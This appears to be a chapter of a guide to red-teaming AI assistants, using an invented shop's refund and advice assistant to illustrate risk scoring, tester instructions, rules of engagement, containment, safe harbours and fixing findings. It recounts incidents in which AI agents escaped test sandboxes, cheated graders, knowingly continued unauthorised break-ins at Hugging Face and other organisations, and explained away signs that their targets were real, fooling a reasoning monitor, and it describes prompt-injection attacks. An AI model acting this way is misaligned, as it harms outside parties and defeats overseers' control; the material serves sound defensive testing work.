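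| Chat, runaway cost | 2 × 5 | 10, untested | 10, untested |
| Help articles, unsafe advice | 5 × 2 | 10, untested | 6, untested |
| Stored notes, refund wrongly paid | 3 × 3 | 9, untested | 9, untested |
| E-mails, runaway cost | 2 × 4 | 8, untested | 8, untested |
| Help articles, data disclosed | 4 × 2 | 8, untested | 8, untested |
| Help articles, refund wrongly paid | 3 × 2 | 6, untested | 6, untested |

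With the lower severity, the testers would look for misplaced personal data in the notes instead of bad advice that comes from a false note. With a severity of 4, the two cells would tie at 12 and someone would have to choose between them. The other five selections stay the same in either case, so the managers need to argue only about the sixth. Trying a few alternative scores like this before the exercise is worthwhile because it shows which disagreements would change what gets tested.

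The table also shows a weakness in the scoring. Help articles have a reachability of 2 because few people can write one. That makes sense for an attacker, but an outdated article about last year's heater is already there, and any customer who asks the right question will get its advice. If the team gave this cell a reachability of 4, it would score 20 and displace either refunds in chat or unsafe advice from the notes. Multiplication can also give the same score to harms that differ in seriousness. Unsafe advice from help articles, which might start a fire, scores 10, and so does runaway cost in chat, which would produce a large bill.

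The report on the exercise must list the seven cells outside the selection as untested, with their scores. They include every open cell for help articles and every open cell for runaway cost, which readers couldn't tell from "six of 13 cells tested" alone. For one of the seven, the catalogue entry records that testers have already obtained a refund through a false note. That cell needs a repair and then a retest, not three more days of searching. It still counts as untested in this exercise.

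### How instructions change the results

After the organization has chosen its cells, it has to instruct the testers. Psychologists call it a "framing effect" when people respond differently to the same problem depending on how it is presented. Feffer and colleagues asked whether the instructions for a red-teaming exercise have a similar effect.

An initial review of 228 earlier works, 38 using human testers and 190 using automated methods, found that instructions varied along thirteen dimensions, including the harm they named, their length, the use of examples, any definition of harm, the expertise required and the pay. Some didn't indicate what counted as harmful, while others defined several categories. Pay ranged from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for ten hours of expert work. Instructions for human testers often limited what they could do, whereas those for models commonly stated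 that no ethical limits applied.

For the experiment, the researchers took five real instruction texts written for people, from Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, the security firm Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). A language model rewrote each text for three kinds of harm (loss of autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) at three levels of detail, producing 45 instruction sets. The same model then acted as the attacker, writing 100 prompts for each set and refining them with an existing automated method.

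Anyone can download the weights of the five main target models. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, graded each reply from 1 to 10, and a grade of 6 or more counted as a successful attack. Of 22,500 attempts, 20,812 produced valid results.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | 0.217 with, 0.144 without |
| Definitions of harm | 0.151 with, 0.187 without |
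| Length | 0.180 short, 0.149 medium, 0.192 long |
| Detail about the harm | 0.183 low, 0.161 medium, 0.173 high |

The kind of harm also affected how often attacks succeeded. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for a typical change of target model. If an attack had a 17% chance of success, roughly the average here, a typical increase would raise it to about 20% for the kind of harm and about 21% for the target model. Two teams testing the same assistant for different harms could therefore get results that differ almost as much as if they had tested different products.

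Instructions that described the harm in more detail usually made attacks less successful, but for psychological harm the most detailed instructions had the highest success rate, 22.7%. For physical harm, attacks on GLM-5.2, the largest of the five main targets, succeeded in 13.9% of attempts when the instructions named the harm broadly and in only about 5% when they were more specific. The researchers suggest that naming a severe danger outright triggers the model's refusals.

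### How far the experiment reaches

The experiment's evidence is strongest for the effects of the kind of harm and the level of detail, because the researchers varied both deliberately. Its evidence on examples and definitions is observational. The researchers compared texts that already had examples with texts that didn't, and they had only five texts.

Feffer and colleagues describe the texts from Anthropic and UK AISI as containing examples, and those from Meta and UK AISI as containing definitions. Because the UK AISI text is in both groups, the difference between the success rates of 0.217 with examples and 0.151 with definitions must come from the other two texts. If each text had about the same number of valid attempts, attacks based on Anthropic's text succeeded about 13 percentage points more often than those based on Meta's. Definitions may be the reason, but testers using Meta's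 text also had to avoid clearly offensive wording and keep their messages short, and either rule could have weakened the attacks.

The main experiment used one attacker and one grader, and the researchers acknowledge that another grader could have produced completely different rates. They repeated the work with an unnamed leading commercial model as attacker and as target, and found the same patterns. Three of the five main targets came from Mistral and two from the GLM family, so the figure of 1.31 may understate how much models differ in general. Together, the factors in the statistical model explained only about 10% of the variation in outcomes. No human testers took part, so it is unknown whether people would respond to the same instructions in the same way.

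Feffer and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret a success rate without knowing the instructions the testers received. Effects of this size don't quite support a claim that strong, but publishing the instructions, or at least describing them, takes little effort. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats a success rate as a statistical estimate of a quantity that a stated threat model has to define. The instructions are a large part of that definition because they determine what the testers attempt.

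### An instruction sheet for the shop

The shop's team writes one sheet for each selected cell. For data disclosed in chat, it might look like this:

| Item | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get the assistant to reveal something about a customer other than the one you are playing |
| Who you are | For two days a fraudster with an account, for one day an ordinary customer with a muddled order |
| What you know | On the first day, only what the website shows; afterwards, also the assistant's instructions |
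| Where to start | Plain requests, then repeated ones, then other languages |
| Counts as success | A name, address or order detail that belongs to another test customer |
| Time | Three days, or until the team leader accepts a serious finding |
| Record | Every attempt, including failures, with the version of this sheet |

The sheet starts the tester with an outsider's knowledge and adds inside knowledge later, which reverses the order in *AI Integrity*. A single tester has to work in this order, because nobody can forget the assistant's instructions after reading them. A team with two testers could give one of them full access from the first morning.

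The team also has to decide whether to give testers a worked example. An example might bring more successes, but testers may then produce variations on it, as Perez and colleagues' attacking model did when it kept returning to the word "invisible". The shop could withhold the example until the second day, as long as the record shows which attempts came after it. The rule for success should stay on the sheet even if definitions lower the success rate, since without it the testers and the grader may disagree about what counts as a success.

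On the two unguided days, the testers get a much shorter sheet with the name of the test system, the limits, and a request for any failure that would embarrass the shop or hurt a customer. They don't see the grid on those days, and at least one of them should not have worked on it.

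## Permission, rules of engagement and containment of the test

Testers get permission from the rules of engagement, which someone with authority over the system signs before testing starts. An instruction sheet describes what to attempt but doesn't authorize it. The rules of engagement list the systems and accounts in scope, the outside parties the test could affect, the data testers may see and keep, the events that stop the test, and the people to call.

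Tests of agents also need containment, meaning technical barriers that keep the test from affecting anything outside it. A human tester who has read the rules will usually respect them, but in 2026 several models under test broke into the systems of uninvolved organisations, which their testers had not meant them to reach.

### Who can give permission

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access programs or data on a computer knowing the access is unauthorised. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers both access without authorisation and access that exceeds it. Good intentions do not amount to authorisation under either Act. In 2022, the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't prevent a company from suing. It is less clear how these laws apply to someone who persuades a public chatbot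 to ignore its instructions, since the chat is open to anyone.

The shop's managing director can authorise attacks on the shop's own assistant and records, but not on the computers of the model's supplier, the payment company or the e-mail provider. The supplier's terms of service may forbid attempts to get round the model's safeguards. A tester who sends hundreds of such attempts could get the shop's account closed, which would take the real assistant offline. The shop should get the supplier's written consent, and use a separate account for the test if the supplier allows it.

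### Content that nobody at the shop can authorise

Some material is illegal to create or keep, whatever the purpose. Under the UK's Protection of Children Act 1978, it is an offence to make an indecent photograph of a child, or an image that looks like one. The Act has a narrow exception for criminal investigations and proceedings, which doesn't cover a company checking its own image generator. The company can instead test the surrounding protections, for example by checking that a filter blocks the request before the model produces anything. But the company will then be less certain about what the model would do if the filter failed.

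In November 2025, the UK government proposed an exception in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. It would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models for this ability under set conditions. US federal law offers a defence to someone who possesses fewer than three such images and promptly destroys or reports them. That defence may help someone who finds the material by accident, but it is a poor basis for a test designed to produce it.

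The law on information about weapons is more complicated. The UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or record information likely to be useful to a terrorist, but a reasonable excuse is a defence. A safety test may well qualify, and the testers would have a stronger case if they had written down its purpose and restricted access to the results beforehand. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act restricts data on the design of nuclear weapons. The government has long maintained that the restriction covers designs people work out for themselves, so a developer should involve the authorities before testing a model on the subject.

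The shop has no reason to test for either kind of material, but its testers might come across some during the two unguided days. Their instruction sheets tell them to record every attempt, so the rules need an exception. If illegal material appears, the tester should stop, make no copy and call the shop's lawyer.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent was supposed to work in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without access to the internet or to other agents. The agents could reach one internal service for installing software packages, and they turned it into a message board and a route to the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models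 and data.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The tasks contributed to the trouble. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents already had the required answer by cheating, but their reasoning included the claim that the grader would also check how they had obtained it. According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly a search for information about the grader. OpenAI's grader did not check how agents obtained their answers, so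 the attack could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. But it was also not running its chain-of-thought monitors, which examine the reasoning a model writes down as it works. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI had by then used the incident to improve its detection of such behaviour.

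The staff had several earlier warnings, which OpenAI lists in its technical report:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an evaluation that was using the package service as a message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4 to 7 July | The agents' activity put the service out of action; OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
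| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident |
| 19 and 20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network led staff to stop the evaluation and connect it with Hugging Face |

On 27 June, the responders had enough information to stop the run, but the decision was left to their judgement. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also setting clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Chain-of-thought monitoring is now required whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, and high-risk code must run behind two independent layers of network isolation.

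The account of the missed warnings comes only from OpenAI, because the investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover the company's response. The account is still fairly credible, since it reflects badly on the company.

The agents also affected parties that no planner would have listed. They used an application owned by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and the account of a user of another company, which OpenAI doesn't name. The rules of engagement should therefore state that anything they don't list is out of bounds.

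Such a rule still needs a technical barrier to enforce it. Some agents declined to take part in the attack, but others wrote that it was probably unauthorised and continued. According to *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026), researchers think that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. That is a reason to improve the models' behaviour too, but the controls are just as necessary.

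### Anthropic, Meta and the tests run by Irregular

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic found six runs, out of 141,006, in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. All six runs took place in or through test environments belonging to Irregular, an outside testing firm.

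The models had to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a fictional company's network. Anthropic told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the models did have access. In one test, the fictional company shared its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real company. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

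Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the incidents at the time, nor did the two affected organisations that Anthropic initially managed to reach. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and notified the organisations on 27 July. In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar objected that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

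While collecting records for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic discovered a fourth incident. It dated from January, so the delay in detection was longer than first thought, at about seven months. The first search missed the incident because it left out a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

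Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It later found that the models had tended to explain away strong evidence that they weren't. One model had stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points in the same test. Testers therefore can't rely on a model to notice that something has gone wrong.

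One of Anthropic's monitoring methods had a similar weakness. When Anthropic tried it on the malicious package case, the monitor missed the danger because it classified the environment as simulated based on the model's written reasoning. A record of network connections, kept where the model can't change it, would have shown the contact with the real internet whatever the model wrote.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to follow these rules:

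- Run the test in a sandbox without internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape beforehand, under close human supervision and without an internet connection.
- Confirm that each task has a solution, because agents often look for other routes when a task is impossible.
- State in the prompt which targets and actions are in scope.
- Monitor the run live, and end it if the model leaves the scope.

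Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction remains valid even if someone misconfigures the environment and makes the claim false.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta and OpenAI had also reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. The OpenAI case was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Irregular said the problem was neither a "sandbox escape" nor a sophisticated attack, and that no issues remained open. According to ComplexDiscovery, a spokesperson attributed Meta's incident to the same environment fault that Anthropic had disclosed, and said the firm was strengthening the security of its tests.

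Several of the largest developers had thus depended on the same firm's test environments. A client can't assume an environment is safe just because other careful companies use it. Before each run, the client can itself check whether a test machine can reach a public website, which takes a minute.

### Tests with live internet access

UK AISI, by contrast, had deliberately given the model it was testing access to the internet. On 4 August, it reported that Claude Mythos 5, running without its cybersecurity safeguards, had taken a series of unauthorised actions online. Without a sealed environment, the institute depended on instructions and supervision to keep the model within its limits. Under its new rules, Anthropic still allows evaluations that need the internet, but for unreleased models it will first work out with the testers whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves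 its scope.

The shop has a smaller version of this problem. To test the assistant's e-mail replies, the shop must let it send e-mails, and a mistyped address could send one to a stranger. The shop can avoid this with a test mail server that delivers only to the testers' accounts.

### A page for the shop's test

The shop can fit its rules on one page. All the details are invented.

| Item | Rule |
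|---|---|
| Authorised by | The managing director, with written consent from the model's supplier |
| Dates | 12 October to 6 November 2026, weekdays from 9 to 5 |
| In scope | A separate copy of the assistant, with its own notes, help articles and order records |
| Out of bounds | The live assistant, real customers' accounts, other companies' computers, and anything else not listed here |
| Accounts | Six invented customers with addresses on the test mail server |
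| Refunds | A dummy ledger that records each refund and has no connection to a bank |
| Outside parties | The model's supplier, the payment company and the e-mail provider; each knows the dates and has a number to call |
| Data | Invented records only; if real personal data appears, note where but make no copy |
| Keeping records | Restricted access; delete after six months, except evidence for catalogue entries |
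| Forbidden content | Sexual material involving children; instructions for weapons. If any appears, stop, make no copy and call the lawyer |
| Check every morning | The copy cannot open a public website or send an e-mail to an outside address; an ordinary refund of 10 euros appears in the dummy ledger |
| Stop the test if | Real customer data appears; a message or payment leaves the copy; the day's bill passes 300 euros; or nobody can explain an alert within 30 minutes |
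| Who can stop it | Any tester or engineer, without asking first |
| Who can restart it | Only the head of IT, in writing, after someone has found the cause |
| Whom to call | The head of IT, then her deputy; the lawyer about personal data or illegal content |

The dummy ledger has to apply the same rules as the real payment software, including the 200-euro limit. If it accepted any amount, a tester might obtain a 5,000-euro refund that the real software would have blocked, while a ledger stricter than the real software would hide a weakness. The payments engineer should therefore compare the two before the first day of testing.

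The morning refund also tests whether the ledger works. OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends confirming that controls work under normal conditions before attacking them. If the ledger were already broken, a tester might mistake a missing refund for a successful defence.

Invented order records protect customers, but they can make the test less realistic. Real orders include misspelt names, shared addresses and customers with two accounts, which might cause the assistant to confuse one person with another. The shop can include such details in its invented records without copying anyone's data.

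The spending limit is necessary because the copy still uses the supplier's real model, and the shop pays for every request. The supplier's system should also enforce the limit, if the account settings allow it. Otherwise, an automated attack left running overnight could lead to a large bill.

Letting anyone stop the test will sometimes waste an hour on a false alarm, which is little time in a 20-day exercise. It also means that a junior tester does not have to persuade a manager to stop it while the assistant is sending e-mails to strangers.

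### Safe harbours for researchers without permission

Many people who find flaws in AI systems have no written permission to test them. A customer might notice that a shop's assistant reveals other people's orders, or a university researcher might test a commercial model without its developer's knowledge. They risk being sued or losing their accounts, even if they want to help.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI developers make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would not take legal action against good-faith research that follows established rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend researchers' accounts for such work. The second promise matters because a developer's automated systems may be unable to tell a researcher's harmful requests from a criminal's. To stop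 criminals from posing as researchers, the paper suggested that independent institutions such as universities could vet applicants, or that developers could offer a fair appeal after a suspension.

When the proposal appeared, companies' existing promises mostly covered conventional security flaws and often left out research into what a model can be made to write. OpenAI, however, had extended its legal safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. In 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that other companies can adopt. A researcher should read the current policy for the specific product, because a company may protect someone who reports a leaking database but not someone who reports a jailbreak.

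A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. The shop could promise not to sue a customer who tests its assistant, but the model's supplier might still close the account that customer holds with it, and a prosecutor could still bring charges. The promise also could not make it lawful to produce forbidden images or read another customer's data.

Even so, the shop could publish a short one. It might allow people to test the assistant from their own accounts if they stop as soon as they see someone else's data, keep no copy and tell the shop. It should exclude refunds, because the public assistant pays real money and the shop would find it hard to tell a researcher from a fraudster who had been caught.

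## Who tests, who decides and how findings get fixed

The shop has permission to test and instructions for each cell, but it still has to choose testers and decide who acts on their findings. The developer who built the assistant knows it best but has the most to lose from a bad result. An outsider has less at stake but may spend several of the 20 days learning how the system works.

### Five kinds of tester

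To test their systems, companies can use employees, contracted experts, government institutes, crowds or bounty hunters paid for each accepted finding. The comparison below is rough because a contract or a competition's rules can change almost any entry.

| Testers | Access | Independence | Skill | Cost to the company | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Deepest, including code and logs | Low | Know the system; may lack medical, legal or cultural knowledge | Salaries | Easy to keep, even when customers ought to know |
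| Contracted experts | Whatever the contract allows, often before release | Moderate, since the client picks and pays them | Deep in one field | High per day | Confidentiality agreement |
| Government institutes | Sometimes models without their safeguards | High | Strongest on severe risks | Mainly staff time | The institute and the company agree on what to publish |
| Crowds | Usually a simulated system | High, though sponsors set the targets | Very uneven | Prizes, platform and judging | Hard to keep among hundreds of people |
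| Bounty hunters | Usually the released product | High | Uneven | Payments, plus time spent sorting reports | Depends on the bounty's terms |

In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) point out that employees usually have secure jobs but may be unable to refuse an assignment or speak publicly about what they find. Outside experts have interests of their own, because companies sometimes reward them with prestige, free use of the model or job prospects instead of money. The essay draws on earlier research into digital labour and offers no new data on red teams.

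### How OpenAI works with outsiders

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), in which the company describes its own process, is the fullest account of hiring outside testers. OpenAI starts with open questions about a model and then looks for people who can answer them. It gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously for GPT-4, but was more concerned with misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. It also considers testers' languages, age, gender and location.

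OpenAI chooses which version of a model to test based on the test's purpose. Testing a model without safeguards shows what it could do if they failed, but this version is awkward to use, and the results may be out of date by launch. A version with some safeguards lets testers try the model's trained refusals. A version with all its model and system safeguards is closer to the product, though it may still lack the monitoring that follows release. Only the released product can be tested with everything in place, but by then the public also has access to it.

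Testers report each prompt with the model's reply, a category, a risk rating and their reasons for the rating. Testers using this process found that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the voice of the person speaking to it. Other testers got sexual images out of an earlier DALL-E system by using "visual synonyms", words for harmless things that look like forbidden ones. Outsiders found these faults, but employees might also have found them.

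Ahmad and colleagues value outside testers partly because outsiders reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest, but some conflicts remain. OpenAI's staff generally decide first what deserves testing, and testers who hope to be invited back have some reason to soften their criticism. Ahmad and colleagues also warn that early access can give testers an unfair advantage in research or business.

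### Crowds and the few people who matter in them

The security firm Gray Swan held a much larger exercise on its online arena from 8 March to 6 April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated settings. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants eventually got every model to show every forbidden behaviour they tested it on. Indirect prompt injection succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks.

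The prizes totalled $171,800, or less than three dollars per successful attack. That excludes the cost of the platform, the simulated settings and the judging. The British and American government institutes coordinated the judging, in which an automated judge assessed each entry first and human experts heard appeals. The prizes also rewarded speed and the number of successes, so participants had reason to reuse an attack that worked.

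A later contest shows how unevenly skill is spread in a crowd. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. They found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and settings, and four of these groups each came from a single person. Ganguli and colleagues had found similarly uneven skill among their crowdworkers. Using a crowd is therefore partly a way to find a few very good testers who were not already known.

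Attack success rates in this contest ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they are weak evidence of how often attacks would succeed in ordinary use. Unlike a stranger writing to the shop, the attackers could see the conversation before writing their hidden instruction and knew exactly which action to cause.

Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times in 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes a three-week public bounty for indirect prompt injection, this time against agent software that companies use. The shop can't afford anything similar, but it can ask its model's supplier whether the model was tested in these events and what the supplier fixed afterwards. For its own 20 days, the shop could sensibly hire one tester to work with the assistant's developer. The tester should start without inside knowledge, as on the instruction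 sheet.

### Red teams and their employers

Good testers achieve little if their employer doesn't want to hear the results. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work in technology companies, outside testing firms, universities and government projects. Two were women, and more than half had under a year's experience. Two interviews were trials, and the other 15 averaged 46 minutes. The researchers labelled passages in the transcripts, sorted the labels into 31 categories and looked for common themes. They found participants through social networks and personal referrals, so the study can identify ways red teaming goes wrong but can't estimate how common they are.

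The work typically had four stages: identifying possible risks, designing tests, running them and proposing fixes. Academic researchers tended to draw the risks from the literature or their own expertise. Company testers got them from developers' hints, talks with clients, aggressive users or a manager's checklist. One participant's team had divided a list of forbidden keywords among its four members and discussed only those words.

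Testing mostly came late. Eleven participants described tests that began after the software was built, and four described tests just before release. Serious flaws found that late are expensive to fix. A tester at an outside firm recalled his boss hinting on the fifth day that the defenders ought to win. Another participant's team broke into the systems behind a weather prediction product, and the defenders could not fix the flaw. Leadership was furious and ordered the team to stop. Ren and colleagues call this organisational resistance.

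They also describe companies that do just enough to satisfy a regulator. An engineer at an online retailer said her company would avoid being the least compliant in AI safety but aim to be "the second least". A skilled and honest red team in such a company may still change very little.

### A catalogue that both sides can read

Ren and colleagues also report that when the defence team has a list of known risks beforehand, it often strengthens the system against those patterns, so testers find less in the known categories. Managers then push testers towards new ideas, and nobody tests the known categories thoroughly.

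The evidence for this is thin. Ren and colleagues illustrate it with one participant, a risk management expert, whose manager told testers to use their imagination because engineers would already have fixed any strategy documented online. The manager was guessing, and the quotation doesn't show that the engineers had fixed anything. Ren and colleagues also recommend lists of risks to testers who have fallen into habits, so they are not arguing against catalogues.

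Preparing for the listed risks is mostly good, because the list exists to prevent those failures, but defenders may block the listed examples without fixing the underlying weakness. The shop can test for this. Suppose its testers have 40 wordings of a false claim about a refund and show the engineers only 20. Before the repair, six wordings in each half succeed. If none of the shown wordings and five of the withheld ones succeed afterwards, the engineers have probably just blocked specific wordings. If at most one in each half succeeds, the repair probably addresses the underlying weakness.

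The catalogue that testers and engineers share should contain techniques, weaknesses and remedies, but the testers should keep some of their exact test cases private. They have to replace those cases once the engineers have seen them. They should also repeat known attacks, even when a manager is sure they were fixed long ago, and keep some time for unguided search. One participant warned that testers who know how a model was trained tend to look for faults that come from the training and miss others.

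### Who has the last word

A red team's report leaves several decisions open, and people make them badly under the pressure of a launch. Ahmad and colleagues describe one that comes up after every campaign. The company has to work out whether an existing policy covers each example and, if none does, whether to write one. They conclude that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and someone accountable for the risks it uncovers. The shop has no outside body to set its thresholds, but it can at least fix them before it sees the results. These rules are invented:

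| Decision | Who makes it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How severe a finding is | The tester proposes a rating from 1 to 5, and the head of customer service confirms it | She neither found the fault nor has to repair it |
| Whether a launch waits | It waits automatically while a finding rated 4 or 5 is open; the head of IT can delay it for less | Whoever wants to launch has to argue for an exception |
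| Whether to live with a remaining risk | The managing director, in writing, for six months at most | A product manager with a deadline would accept too much |
| Whether a repair works | A tester who did not write it | Engineers tend to test the case they had in mind |
| What happens if the product team disagrees | The managing director decides within five working days, and the feature stays off until then | Delay should not favour either side by accident |

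The shop keeps both opinions on record, whichever prevails. If the managing director overrules a tester and the harm then occurs, the shop will want to know why the warning didn't persuade anyone.

The managing director can accept the risk of losing an occasional 200 euros, because it is the shop's money, but can't accept the risk of a heater fire on behalf of a customer who never agreed to it. If the assistant gives unsafe advice, the shop should stop it from advising on that subject until someone has repaired the fault. It could, for example, have the assistant send customers the manufacturer's manual instead.

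### Finding faults and repairing them

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a sensible division of work at Microsoft, where the red team finds risks and the product teams reduce them. Product teams know their code and will have to maintain the repairs for years. A red team that covers more than 100 products could hardly maintain repairs in all of them. Testers who don't write the repairs also have no reason to test them leniently.

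However, a finding can stall between the teams. The product team may treat it as someone else's opinion, or block only the example in the report because it never learned why the attack worked. Some of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed did both jobs. One planned and ran attacks, wrote the report and suggested improvements to other departments. Combining the jobs keeps the knowledge in one place, but daily contact with developers can make testers' attacks more predictable.

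Microsoft's division of work is better if the testers stay involved until the retest. They can explain the attack to the engineers and try to break the fix, while the product team stays responsible for the code. In a very small company, one person may have to both find and fix a fault, but somebody else can still run the retest.

### One finding, from report to retest

The shop's catalogue already contains an entry on false approvals in the customer notes. All the details of what follows are invented.

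| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A tester reports that 3 of 20 attempts led to a refund that no employee had approved |
| 2 | The tester proposes severity 3. The payments engineer wants 2, because no refund can exceed 200 euros. The head of customer service confirms 3, because a fraudster could repeat the trick |
| 3 | The payments engineer takes on the approval check, and the assistant's developer takes on the notes. Until both finish, staff pay any refund that depends on an approval |
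| 12 | The payment software now looks up approvals in the staff system, and every note shows who made the claim |
| 13 | The retest finds no wrongly paid refunds but two new problems |
| 17 | A second retest finds neither problem |
| 18 | The tester updates the entry and closes it |

On day 13 the tester repeats the original attack 20 times, and the shop pays nothing. A single failed attempt would have been weak evidence, because when Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed. An attack that still worked 15% of the time would fail all 20 times in about 4% of such retests. The tester can also send refund requests without an approval straight to the payment software. The software's approval check is ordinary code, so a few requests are enough to show whether it works.

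The repair caused the first new problem. The developer wanted the assistant to explain why it had refused a refund, so he let it read the approval records. These included a staff remark about another customer at the same address, which the assistant repeated in the chat. The repair was meant to stop a loss of severity 3, but it created a leak of severity 4. The staff remarks were also a new channel into the model that the shop's grid didn't list. The developer removed the channel by having the staff system return only "yes" or "no".

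The second problem affects honest customers. Two of 20 genuine approvals fail because staff entered them under the wrong order number. A retest that repeated only the attack would have missed both this problem and the leak. Retests should also cover ordinary use and the neighbouring cells of the grid, particularly where the repair gives the model new data or new powers.

In two of the final 20 attempts, the assistant still treats a false note as true and promises a refund, which the payment software then blocks. The entry counts a promise without a payment as a near miss, which may be too lenient. Gillespie and colleagues mention that Air Canada was found liable in 2024 for an incorrect claim by its customer service chatbot. The tester therefore opens a separate entry for false promises, and the managing director has to decide whether the shop can accept them for now.

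The updated entry records the new software versions, the repairs, the date of the retest and a link to the leak. The shop also keeps the test to rerun after any change that the entry lists as a reason to retest. OpenAI does this on a larger scale. For DALL-E 3, it had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers' and turned the result into a repeatable check.

Such a check guards against old faults, but somebody still has to look for new ones. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign of levelling off. Many of the successes were variations on the same trick, so they don't amount to thousands of separate weaknesses. Even so, a week of testing that finds nothing after a repair would be poor evidence that no weaknesses remain. The shop should therefore plan at least two rounds of attack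 and repair before a launch.

### Looking after the testers

Some testers spend their days prompting models for descriptions of child abuse, suicide or racial hatred. They have to imagine what a malicious person would ask, get the model to answer and document the result. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) think this can be harder on people than reviewing what others have made, because testers help create the material. They cite interviews in which red teamers reported poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and guilt. But they also note that the testers in Anthropic's early study felt positive about their tasks. The effects probably depend on the material and on how long people work with it.

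Nobody has good figures on distress among red teamers, so researchers use studies of content moderators, who review what people post online. Those studies conflict. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey of 188 moderators in which 93.1% had moderate to severe distress. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, studied a large sample at an international company and found moderate to severe distress in just over a quarter. Their results mostly matched those of two earlier studies, so the lower figure seems safer to quote, though it is still high for any job.

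Pendse and colleagues suggest protecting red teamers with practices from other professions. Actors use short routines to step out of a role and talk afterwards about how it felt to play it. Conflict photographers learn to recognise their own signs of strain and reduce their exposure when these appear. Managers can vary the cases they assign to social workers. These practices could plausibly help red teamers, and most are inexpensive, but they haven't been tested on them.

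The evidence from moderators is a little firmer. A study described in *When Testing AI Tests Us* found lower distress among moderators who talked to colleagues and among those whose employer made mental health services available, but using the services was not significantly linked to lower distress. The services may still help, since the people who seek them out may be the ones who feel worst. Some moderators avoid therapy because they fear upsetting the therapist. Spence and DeMarco want employers' wellbeing services evaluated more broadly.

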